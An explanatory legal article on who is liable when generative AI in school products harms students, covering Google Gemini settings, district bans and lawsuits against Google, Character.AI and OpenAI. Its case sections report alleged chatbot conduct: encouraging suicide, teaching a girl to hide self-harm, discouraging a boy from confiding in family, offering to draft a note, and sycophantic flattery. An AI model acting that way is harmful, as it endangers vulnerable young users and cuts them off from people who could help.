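# Who is liable when generative AI in education products harms a student

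## How generative AI reaches students and what a lawsuit must show

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or speech in response to a user's request. American students now use it at school, on accounts and laptops the school supplies, to make flashcards, draft essays or get help with maths. Some of its output harms them, and a family that wants redress must identify someone who is legally responsible.

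Three parties are the main candidates for liability. The developer trains the model. The vendor sells the school a product that contains a model, often another company's. The district is the public body that runs the schools and decides which accounts, devices and software students get. One company can be both developer and vendor. Google, for example, trains the Gemini models and also supplies classroom software, a search engine and the operating system of the Chromebook laptops on which many students use these products.

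No general federal statute assigns liability for what an AI system tells a child, so families rely mostly on ordinary injury law. Under that law, a great deal depends on control, including who chose the model, who set its filters, who could have switched it off, and who holds a record of the conversation. The answers differ with how the model reached the student.

### A chatbot on a school account

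In the simplest arrangement, students use a general-purpose chatbot through a school login. Google opened its Gemini chatbot to students aged 13 and over on US school accounts in June 2024 and let administrators turn it on or off, according to THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024). Google later removed the age limit, according to Neowin's *Google brings Gemini to all Workspace for Education subscribers*.

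Google chooses the model and sets the filters. The district can turn Gemini on or off for different groups of students, but it has little say over subject matter. Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, says in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that once Gemini is on, administrators cannot stop students from talking to it about personal, emotional or mental health troubles. Administrators can search and export Gemini conversations through Vault, Google's archive tool for accounts managed by an organisation. A district that can read the conversations will find it harder to argue that it could not have known about a problem, although few districts are likely to have the staff to read them routinely.

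From 10 August 2026, Google made the Gemini tab in Google Classroom, the platform where teachers post assignments, available to students of every age. Previously, only students aged 18 and over had it. The tab was on by default, but Google (2026) set a condition that matters for liability. Students got the tab only if their administrators had already given them access to Gemini or to Gemini Notebook, a study tool that works from class materials. If a district had turned off Gemini in Classroom for students, it stayed off. To exclude only under-18s, an administrator had to put them in a separate group and turn off the tab for that group.

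Google had announced the plan in June and said this gave schools time to prepare, but many were not ready. For *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, Jiang (2026) interviewed a high school principal in Ohio who learned of the change from a news story. If using the tab harmed a student, Google could point to the district's earlier decision to allow Gemini, and the district could respond that it never decided to give nine-year-olds a chatbot alongside their homework.

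Other developers set different limits on student access. Microsoft turns its Copilot chatbot off by default for school accounts, and administrators can turn it on only for students 13 and over. OpenAI offers its teenage version of ChatGPT on personal accounts, which school districts don't control, and Anthropic bars minors from using Claude. Jiang found that Gemini was the only chatbot open to school students of all ages, from kindergarten through the end of high school.

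### AI inside search and documents

Students can also encounter generative AI without opening a chatbot. Google Search shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary links, and it offers AI Mode, which answers questions in conversation. Klein (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that design programs such as Canva and PowerPoint now include generative features, as do some translation and read-aloud tools.

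Google again picks the model and the filters, but for a long time it gave schools no way to turn off the AI in its search. Torney wrote in August that no parent, administrator or student could do so. That was true of Google's own controls, but some districts had by then started to build their own. Rubin reports in *Google Says Schools Can’t Have Search Without AI* that Fairfax County in Virginia wrote a browser plug-in that hides the AI answers, and that Niles Community Schools in Michigan published a free extension that does the same, with a warning that Google often changes its search page. On 4 November the filtering company Securly announced that its product blocked both features. A court could treat these workarounds as evidence against Google, because they show that a safer arrangement was possible, and against any district that did nothing, because it could have had one.

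The record of what a student saw is also less complete than with a chatbot. Google holds the search activity. Torney noted that in August it was introducing a history setting that covers under-18 school accounts unless someone opts out. A district's filtering software may record only how long a student spent in each app.

Google changed its approach on 3 November 2026, when it announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search itself would be off for K-12 accounts "until school administrators explicitly turn them on" (also quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*). The change takes effect in early 2027. ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026) explains that a school that refuses the AI tools also loses the search engine, because Google has built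 AI into Search.

Critics saw this as coercion. Senator Ed Markey wrote to Google that schools must now either expose students to potentially harmful technology or lose an important research tool. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reports that Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called the announcement a cynical effort to hold districts "hostage". Some education nonprofits were less critical, telling Rubin that Google had finally given districts the off switch they wanted but had explained it badly.

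From 2027, an administrator will have deliberately chosen to allow Gemini wherever a student uses it on a school account, so Google will have better evidence that the district consented. But the choice is not very free when the alternative to AI is going without Google Search, and a district's lawyers would argue this.

Google also announced a pilot in which Search detects some homework requests from student accounts and guides the student through the problem instead of giving the answer. This is some evidence that the company can treat a child's search differently from an adult's.

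### A vendor's tool on another company's model

With tutoring and classroom products, a vendor stands between the AI model's developer and the student. Typically the vendor licenses the model, writes standing instructions that shape its replies, and adds its own filters to the developer's. Securly, for example, has built its own AI interface over large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. The vendor chooses the model and can change it, possibly without the school noticing.

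New York City's current pilots, for example, include five products for high schools, listed in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026): Quill for reading and writing, Edia for maths, Brisk Teaching, Playlab, and Intel AI-Ready Schools. In Brisk Teaching, the teacher selects the texts and sets the objectives and guardrails, so a fourth person shares control. The city has published the products' names and the weekly minutes each student may spend on them, but not the models they run on. A parent may have to ask the vendor, or sue, to learn which developer was involved.

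The district can end the arrangement by withdrawing its approval. New York City Public Schools says in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* that the city's standing review of software currently covers data privacy and security, and that the school system still has to build the capacity to judge bias and teaching value. The Mayor's Office says that safety standards also guided the choice of the five pilots. For other software, the city's approval does not show that anyone tested what the tool tells a child.

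The vendor normally keeps the transcripts, and the contract determines who else may see them. New York State law requires each vendor to sign an agreement on how it handles student information and to explain what it collects.

### The moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest US districts responded by stopping most student use. On 2 September 2026, New York announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI from its classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, which covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of enrolment. It also banned companion chatbots, which can serve as a friend or confidant, in every grade. At most 50,000 high school students may join pilots, under a teacher's direct supervision. Assistive technology for students with disabilities is exempt.

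Los Angeles went further within hours, blocking generative AI for students of all ages on school devices for the 2026-27 school year, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). The district had previously let students 13 and over use AI tools under supervision. Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* reports that the block applies to an estimated 378,000 students and works through a web filter called Lightspeed. The block also applies when a student signs in to a district profile on a personal device, but the district cannot stop that student from using a private account on a phone.

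AI in search was a problem from the beginning. The district disabled AI Mode when the school year began, but at first it only told students not to interact with the AI summaries. Klein called this an imperfect solution because students cannot "unsee" an answer. The district disabled AI Overviews in November.

A district that bans a tool as unsafe for twelve-year-olds gives a future plaintiff written evidence that it knew of the risk. The moratorium may also help the district if the student bypassed the block, but it does not settle who is liable.

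### The kinds of harm

Injury law handles some AI harms much better than others, and the differences matter from the first page of a lawsuit.

Self-harm and damage to mental health are the most serious harms. A chatbot may miss the signs of a crisis, as testers found with Gemini's school version, or may agree with a despairing student when a person would have called for help. The law clearly treats death and psychiatric illness as injuries, and the parties usually dispute what caused them.

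Sexual content is the harm with a documented example in a primary classroom. In December 2025, fourth graders (aged nine or ten) at Delevan Drive Elementary School in Los Angeles had to write a book report on Pippi Longstocking and then draw a cover or make one with AI. One girl asked Adobe Express for Education, design software that her teacher had provided, for "long stockings a red headed girl with braids sticking straight out". CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, reported that the software's recently added AI feature returned sexualised pictures of women in lingerie and bikinis. *AI images scandalized a California elementary school*, Piedmont Exedra's reprint of the story, says that the girl's parent, Jody Hughes, contacted other parents, who said they got similar results on school-issued devices. The girl had asked for nothing improper, and if the other parents are right, the result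 was not an isolated one.

Another group consists of dangerous instructions, such as how to build a weapon or misuse a medicine. In these cases, the injured person may never have used the software.

A model can also generate a false claim, presented as fact, that a named teacher or classmate committed a crime. The person named may sue for defamation, the publication of a false and damaging statement.

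Poor teaching is probably the most common harm and the hardest to sue over. An AI tutor may explain fractions incorrectly or do the student's work. Google's AI search features completed all 180 homework assignments that Torney's institute gave them. Most American courts have refused to hear claims that a school taught a student badly, partly because nobody can say with confidence what the student would otherwise have learned.

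### What an injured student must prove

In a typical injury claim, the plaintiff, the person suing, has to prove four things. A parent at Delevan Drive who sued over the pictures would have to prove all four.

The parent would first need to show that the defendant had a legal duty to take care towards the child. A company that markets software for schools can hardly say that it did not expect children to use it. Duty is also fairly easy to argue against a school, which has charge of pupils during the day. It is harder to argue against a developer that licensed a model to a vendor and never dealt with the school, because the developer would say that it relied on the vendor to make the model suitable for children.

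The parent must next show breach or defect, depending on the theory. Negligence requires carelessness, for instance that the vendor opened an image generator to nine-year-olds without testing ordinary classroom requests. Strict product liability requires a defect in the product but not carelessness. The parent might allege a design defect, which is a flaw in how the whole product line works, and the other families' results would help show one. The other possibility is a failure to warn, which means the maker knew or should have known of the risk and did not tell the school. These product liability claims assume that software counts as a product, which defendants often dispute.

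To prove cause, a plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the link between them is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. At Delevan Drive the link is short, since a child typed a request and a picture appeared. In a suicide case the link may involve months of conversation, an existing illness, family trouble and other websites, and the defendant will raise each of them.

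A lawsuit must also show damage, which would be hard for the Delevan Drive parent. Courts readily award compensation for bodily injury, medical bills and diagnosed illness, but many states allow it for shock or upset without physical injury only in narrow circumstances. A product can therefore fail badly in front of witnesses and still leave a family with little to sue for. Some statutes avoid this problem through a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the statute itself, sometimes for a fixed sum.

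Even a complete claim can fail on a defence. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, protects online services from liability as publishers of content created by third parties. A central dispute is whether it protects output generated by a company's own model. Companies also argue that the First Amendment protects the output as speech. School districts rely on governmental immunity, which bars suits against public bodies unless the law allows them. A defendant may also blame the student's own conduct, invoke the terms of service, or argue preemption, meaning that federal law displaces state law.

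### From complaint to verdict

A complaint opens a lawsuit and contains one side's allegations, which no court has tested. News reports often blur the stages of a lawsuit, which makes it easy to mistake these allegations for findings. For example, on 1 December 2026, parents from eight states filed a class action against Google in a Texas federal court, seeking an order to remove Gemini from its education products but no damages, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). Their complaint shows that they sued and what they allege, but it is not evidence of what Gemini did to anyone.

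The defendant commonly responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then give the family a claim. If the judge denies the motion, the case continues, but the family must still prove its allegations. If the judge grants it, the family may lose even if everything it alleged is true, for example because of Section 230. Judges sometimes let the family rewrite the complaint and try again.

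A case that survives enters discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. This stage may matter more than any other for AI claims, because the company's test results, internal warnings and choice of filters rarely come out any other way. Afterwards, either side can ask for summary judgment, a decision without trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts.

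A verdict is the jury's decision after hearing the evidence. In a civil case, the jury only has to find that the plaintiff's account is more likely true than not, a much lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial. The verdict decides responsibility between the parties to that case and does not bind later juries. The judge may still reduce the award or set the verdict aside, and an appeal court may reverse it. Legal rules that other courts must follow come from appeal decisions, which take years.

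Most cases end sooner, in a settlement. The defendant usually pays without admitting fault, and the terms often stay secret. The defendant may pay because the claim is strong, or just to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. Many states require a judge to approve a settlement made for a child, but the judge decides whether the deal is fair to the child, not who caused the harm.

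## The lawsuits over Google's AI on school accounts

Families brought two lawsuits against Google in late 2026 over AI that children reached through their schools. In *Emma v. Google*, the parents of a 13-year-old girl say that the AI in Google's search engine, on a laptop her school required her to use, brought her close to suicide. The other, a class action in Texas, seeks to have Gemini removed entirely from Google's education products and is not based on a single incident. No judge has ruled on the facts of either case, so the accounts of Google's conduct are the families' allegations.

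### What Emma's parents allege

Emma, whose real name the court papers withhold, was a seventh grader in Charlotte, North Carolina. Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint, *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), describes her as a straight-A student and musician with no history of mental illness. BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reports that her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, but she could still use Google Search, which contained AI Mode. Her lawyers say in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that she never went looking for a chatbot and that AI Mode appeared one day in response to an ordinary search.

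She began using it heavily in December 2025, the month Google released its Gemini 3 Flash model. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month, late into the night and as soon as she woke. Her parents allege that Gemini persuaded her that she was seriously mentally ill, answered her questions about suicide, and taught her how to hide her distress and self-harm from her family and friends. On 13 February she started a Google document titled "Funeral", and she returned to it with Gemini's help over the following month.

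On 17 March, the school's monitoring software, made by another company, flagged the document. News reports say that the school then warned the parents. The lawyers say that the school had misconfigured the software, which was still sending alerts to a counsellor who had left nine months earlier, and that the former counsellor contacted the family. Emma's mother, who was away from home, logged into the school account and watched her daughter writing a suicide note. Emma's father intervened. The parents took Emma for an emergency psychiatric evaluation, and she now has therapy every week, according to Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026), which reprints part of a New York Times report.

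Both sides can use the alert. Emma's lawyers stress that Google's products never issued "an alert of any kind", and they can argue that if another company's software spotted the danger in a document stored by Google, Google could have too. Google could answer that schools buy monitoring software for this purpose, and that this school set its software up badly. It could add that scanning every child's writing for signs of a crisis produces false alarms and invades privacy. But the faulty alert does not answer the claim about the conversations themselves, which had been going on for months.

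The parents also allege that Google withholds transcripts of these conversations on student accounts, though people with personal accounts can see theirs in full, so neither schools nor parents know what a child has discussed. Administrators can export chats from the Gemini app, but Emma's conversations took place in Search. If the allegation is right, her school blocked the Gemini app but was left with the AI in Search, whose records it could not read. The family has some of her messages, which its lawyers quote, and the rest should come out in discovery.

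The parents also allege that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its co-founder Sergey Brin knew Gemini 3 Flash was dangerous and rushed it out to catch up with competitors. They cite the model's poor results on youth mental health in tests by KORA, a nonprofit research initiative. Those results may show that the model was unsafe, but the family will probably need Google's internal documents to prove what the executives knew before the release.

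The parents say their daughter was healthy and fell ill only after she began using AI Mode heavily. That order of events supports their case, but less than it seems to, because a girl who was becoming ill for some other reason might also have used a chatbot more and more.

### The eight claims

Bot Mutiny lists eight legal grounds for the family's lawsuit. For each, the family must also prove that Google's conduct or product was a cause of Emma's injuries.

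| Claim | What the family must prove |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, design defect | AI Mode was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or the risks of its design outweighed the benefits |
| Strict liability, failure to warn | Google gave no adequate warning of a risk that experts knew or could have known about and that ordinary users would not have recognised |
| Negligent design | Google designed AI Mode with less care than a reasonable company would have taken |
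| Negligent failure to warn | A reasonable company in Google's position would have warned students, parents or schools |
| Negligence | Google failed in some other way to take reasonable care, for example in deciding when to release the model and to whom |
| Fraudulent concealment | Google deliberately hid an important fact that it had a duty to disclose, and the family would have acted differently had they known it |
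| Negligent infliction of emotional distress | Google's carelessness caused serious emotional distress |
| California's companion chatbot law | AI Mode counts as a companion chatbot, and Google broke one of the law's rules |

SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that product liability law also covers manufacturing defects. But those are faults in individual units, and Emma's parents object to how AI Mode works for everyone.

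The claims overlap deliberately. Strict liability applies only to products, so if the judge decides that AI Mode is a service, the strict liability claims fail but the negligence claims can continue. Fraudulent concealment is harder to prove than negligence, but it could bring punitive damages, which a jury awards to punish the defendant.

The choice of state law could also remove claims. North Carolina, where Emma lives and where the harm happened, does not allow strict liability in product cases, but California does, which is likely one reason the parents sued Google in its home state. Google can still argue that North Carolina law should apply, and the California court would then weigh the two states' interests.

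### Google's reply

José Castañeda, a Google spokesperson, told AFP that the company was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. Google argues that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm content and against attempts to get around those safeguards. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, responded that Emma "was able to keep going back over and over and over again".

Both could be right. A safeguard might interrupt one conversation without affecting the next, and the parents say the harm built up over thousands of messages. The key evidence is how often the safeguards were triggered, what Emma saw when they were, and whether Gemini behaved differently afterwards. Google should have this in its logs.

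Google is in a weaker position on control. Emma's school could block the Gemini app but, as administrators elsewhere have complained, Google's settings gave schools no way to turn off the AI in Search. A Google executive told the New York Times that this is because "search and AI are deeply integrated". Google could still argue that some districts have used browser plug-ins to hide the AI answers. The parents did not sue the school district, which could have invoked governmental immunity as a public body, but Google may still try to shift some of the blame to it.

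### From Santa Clara to federal court

BNN Bloomberg, the New York Times and Bot Mutiny say that the parents sued on Monday 2 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny gives a case number from Santa Clara County Superior Court, 26CV507724. The family's lawyers, who announced the case on 4 November, give that day as the date. The dates probably differ because the case moved from state to federal court. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that it reached federal court in California on 4 November, and the file name of the complaint on the lawyers' website combines that date with a docket number in the federal style.

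A defendant can usually move a case this way, which is called removal, when the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. A company sued in its home state normally cannot remove on that ground, but the restriction refers to defendants who have already been formally served with the complaint. Some companies therefore remove cases within days, before they are served, and courts disagree about whether this is allowed. The speed of this removal suggests that Google may have done the same. If it did, the parents had 30 days, until 4 December, to ask the federal judge to send the case back. No ruling had appeared by then.

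The eight claims stay the same after removal to federal court, because federal judges apply state injury law in cases like this, but the procedure changes. A federal jury must be unanimous, while nine of twelve jurors are enough in a California civil trial. The courts also have different rules on evidence of later safety changes, such as the off-by-default policy for school accounts that Google announced on 3 November, the day after the parents sued. In a California state court, a family suing under strict liability can use such a change as evidence of a defect. The federal rules forbid that use, but allow the evidence if the defendant disputes that the change was feasible.

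Google also has some reason for optimism in federal court. *Google likely to dodge US design defect lawsuit aimed at ed-tech tools* (Dinzeo, 2026) reported in July that a federal judge expected to dismiss an earlier suit over harmful content on school Chromebooks because of Section 230. Emma's lawyers will try to distinguish their case by arguing that Google's own model wrote the messages.

### The class action in Texas

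The EdTech Law Center also helped bring the Texas case, with the law firm McKool Smith, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law. They filed it on 1 December in the Marshall division of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas. *Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 146-page complaint against Google, its parent company Alphabet, and its AI unit DeepMind. Eight parents are suing for themselves and for 11 children in California, Georgia, Illinois, Indiana, New York, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and Texas.

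The parents allege that Google knowingly supplied schools with defective products and used its dominant position to make schools accept them. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue Google to Block Gemini in School Education Products* (2026) reports their claims that Gemini lets students hand off assignments and so lose practice in thinking, may lead children to seek psychotherapy from a chatbot instead of from family or professionals, and lacks safeguards for conversations about suicide. The parents also point to lower test scores in Boston, Denver and New York City after Google's AI tools were switched on or promoted there. The scores are weak evidence, since many other things affect them. Boston and Denver are also outside the eight states where the plaintiffs live.

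The complaint has ten counts. Several match Emma's, including design defect, failure to warn, negligence and the California chatbot law. The most unusual is a claim under Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute, which the parents base on their constitutional right to due process. Meetali Jain, who heads Tech Justice Law, called the case fundamentally "a civil rights case" in the group's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). Section 1983 applies to people acting with government authority. Because Google is a private company, the parents would have to show that it acted so closely with public schools that the law should treat it as part of the state, which courts seldom accept about a supplier.

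The parents mainly want an order eliminating access to Gemini across Google's education products, which they say about 35 million American children use. They list 11 alternatives in case the judge will not go that far. One would turn Gemini off by default and require a parent's verified consent before a school could turn it on. Others would let schools turn off the AI in Search, or stop Google from making Search conditional on accepting AI. Google's own change for 2027 also turns Gemini off by default, but it lets administrators, rather than parents, decide whether to turn it on.

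Castañeda responded that Google gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms and that it would review the claims (Quasim, 2026, *Parents sue Google over Gemini AI use in US schools*). The Alphabet Workers Union, which includes Google workers, sided with schools on one point, petitioning executives to let them disable the AI in Search and keep the rest, according to EconoTimes.

### Why the parents want an order instead of money

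A class action for damages would be hard to win. Before one plaintiff can represent millions of others, a judge must certify the class, which for damages generally means finding that the members' shared questions outweigh their individual ones. Here much would depend on what each child typed, what Gemini replied, and what harm followed. The federal rules are easier on a class that asks only for a court order, provided that the defendant has treated all its members in much the same way, as Google did with its default settings.

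A court order also suits the injury, because lost practice in critical thinking is hard to value in money, and damages paid years later would not restore it. A class action that seeks only an order does not usually stop the children in it from suing later for their own injuries. A plaintiff who wins the civil rights claim under Section 1983 can also recover lawyers' fees, even if the court awards no damages.

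To get a permanent injunction, a plaintiff must normally show an injury that money cannot repair and persuade the judge that the order would be fair to both sides and would not harm the public. Google would argue that removing Gemini everywhere would take it away from schools, teachers and parents who want it. Much of this objection would not apply to the more limited fallback orders.

### Standing and *Thele v. Google*

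The Texas parents must first show standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A plaintiff who wants an injunction must also face a real and immediate threat of future harm.

*Thele v. Google*, decided against other Google users on 7 July 2026, shows the difficulty. Users of Gmail, Chat and Meet complained that Google had turned Gemini on by default in those services, after earlier asking users to opt in. They said Gemini could have picked up sensitive financial, medical or employment information from their private messages. Vivian Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies, explains that the federal court in Northern California found no concrete injury because the plaintiffs did not identify any personal data that Gemini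 had accessed or used. The court also found that they lacked standing to seek an injunction, noting that they could remove any future risk by switching the feature off. *AI Privacy Suit Against Google Dismissed For Lack Of Alleged Specific Harm* (Mealey's, 2026) records that the judge allowed them to amend their complaint.

The Texas court does not have to follow *Thele*, but it applies the same constitutional test, and Google will surely cite the case. The privacy claims look the most vulnerable, unless the parents can say what information Gemini took from a particular child. The claims about self-harm face a similar problem if none of the 11 children had a conversation about self-harm. General warnings about "an entire generation", as the lawyers' statement puts it, will not be enough. One child with a specific injury could be enough, because a class action usually needs only one named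 plaintiff with standing for each claim and each kind of court order the plaintiffs seek.

The parents have a stronger argument than the plaintiffs in *Thele* about the ability to turn the AI off, because those adults could disable Gemini themselves, while neither a child on a school account nor the child's parents can. Google will reply that from early 2027 its AI will be off until a school turns it on, so any future harm will come from the school's decision. The parents can answer that this decision is hardly voluntary when schools face the threat of losing Google Search. Plaintiffs in districts that already block the AI would find it harder to show an immediate threat of harm.

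The Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) gives the parents some help. The Court accepted that a substantial and imminent risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction, even where it would not support a claim for damages. The parents also allege that Google took away their choice by activating Gemini in schools without telling them. This injury does not depend on anything Gemini wrote, and if a court accepts it as a concrete harm, it has already happened. But it fits best with the Section 1983 claim, which has the problem that Google is not a government body.

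### What each suit could establish

Emma's parents do not have this difficulty with standing, since they allege a specific injury to their daughter, but they must prove what caused it. A verdict for them would mean that a jury thought Google was probably responsible for her illness. It would not require Google to change anything for other students, although a large award might persuade the company to. A pretrial ruling could have wider influence. If the judge refused to dismiss the case and treated AI Mode as a product outside Section 230, lawyers for other injured students would cite that decision long before any trial.

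The Texas parents could win an order that changes what children across the country see on school laptops, even if no court decides whether Gemini made a particular child ill. A court could also dismiss their case for lack of standing before deciding whether Gemini is safe. Families could then sue again with better facts, or in state courts, some of which have looser rules on standing.

If the two cases settled, Google could pay Emma's family on confidential terms. A judge would have to hold a hearing and find the class settlement fair to the whole class, so any promise Google made in it about Gemini in schools would normally be public.

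## The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI, and the dispute over cause

The two Google cases are only weeks old. Families have been suing other chatbot companies since 2024, and those lawsuits have gone further, although none has reached a jury. The most prominent lawsuits involving minors concern three boys who died by suicide after months of talking with a chatbot. None of their families sued a school. Two of the boys had first used OpenAI's ChatGPT for schoolwork.

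### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play famous or invented characters, and he grew attached to one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In the ABA Journal article *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, his mother, Megan Garcia, says that he quit the basketball team, his grades fell and he shut himself in his room. His parents found him a tutor and a therapist. He died in February 2024, and Garcia says she learned of his relationship with the chatbot only after his death.

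In October 2024 Garcia, a lawyer, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in federal court in Florida. She also sued Google, which had invested heavily in the company. She alleged that the conversations were sexually explicit, and that when her son wrote about suicide, the chatbot's replies seemed to encourage him.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue, including strict liability, negligence and wrongful death. She declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and she let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design. In July she refused to allow an early appeal of the order (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Google maintained it "never had a role in designing or managing" Character.AI's models. Character.AI introduced a separate model for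 under-18s and later barred them from open-ended chats.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms.

The settlements leave other families with little law to rely on. A settlement is a contract that binds only the people who sign it, and the rules of evidence generally stop a later plaintiff from using it to prove that the company was at fault. Lawyers can still cite Conway's order, but a trial judge's order does not bind other judges. She was ruling only on a motion to dismiss, so she made no finding about why Sewell died, and the case settled before the court reached the merits, as Mondaq notes. Questions that an appeal court might have decided remain open, such as whether a large investor can be liable for a chatbot that it says it did not run.

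### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by his family's law firm, Edelson PC, describes his questions about geometry, chemical formulas, the Hundred Years' War and Spanish verbs. By late autumn he was writing about anxiety and feeling that life was meaningless. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from confiding in his family, discussed suicide with him in detail and offered to draft a note. He died on 11 April 2025.

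Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors.

Much of their case concerns two changes to OpenAI's instructions for ChatGPT. They say the chatbot originally refused to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the company allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to leave the conversation. On 12 February 2025, they say, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April,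 and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

The February change is useful evidence because OpenAI made it for reasons unrelated to Adam, so his worsening health cannot explain it. But his parents say ChatGPT was already giving him dangerous information by January, so the February change cannot explain how the trouble began, though it may explain why it got worse. The May 2024 change came before he used ChatGPT regularly, so there is no earlier period of regular use to compare.

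OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025. It said that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the terms of use and got around the safeguards, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

### The suit over Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib was 15 and lived in Rabieh, Lebanon. He began using ChatGPT in 2023, when he was about 12 or 13, for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). His family says the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. ChatGPT allegedly began acting as a philosophy mentor and led him, unprompted, to believe that a person of good character was bound to suffer. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI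 Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father, Charbel Habib, said the words "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

The family alleges that in late March 2026 Mathias asked the chatbot whether he should end his life, and that it did not end the conversation or alert anyone. He died in April.

His family sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI cannot argue, as it did in *Raine*, that an earlier illness explains the death. But many ill teenagers never see a doctor, so the lack of a diagnosis does not prove he was well.

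The date also helps the family, because OpenAI had been defending the Raine suit for seven months when Mathias wrote those messages and would struggle to say that it had never considered such a death possible. OpenAI may argue that Lebanese law applies or that a court in Lebanon should hear the case, but it would have difficulty arguing that its own home city is an inconvenient place for a trial.

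### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

In November 2025, lawyers for seven other families and users filed new suits against OpenAI. They then asked a court to coordinate the suits with *Raine*, using a California procedure that puts similar lawsuits from different counties before one judge. One of the new suits concerned a minor, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

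*Order Re*, issued by the San Francisco Superior Court and dated 3 February 2026, coordinated twelve cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Judge Stephen Murphy made the order. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, probably because their case was older and they did not want to wait for the others. The order paused every case until a trial judge took over.

That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers in August to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), and warned them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay". By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, including the Habib family's. By early December there was no public report of a trial date in any of the three boys' cases, or of a ruling in the coordinated group on whether the claims are legally sound.

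Coordination keeps the lawsuits separate, unlike a class action. Each family must still prove its own case, but the judge decides shared legal questions once and manages one exchange of documents. Courts usually then try a few test cases, and the results help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. A published decision by California's Court of Appeal would bind every trial court in the state, so this group of cases could well produce the binding rule that *Garcia* did not.

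A federal judge could rule on some of the same questions before the state courts do. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, because the state proceedings would not settle all the claims in the federal suit.

### Lawsuits by states

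Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. On 1 June, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in Highlands County (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). It was the first state to sue OpenAI, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT has contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide, and he wants to hold Altman personally liable.

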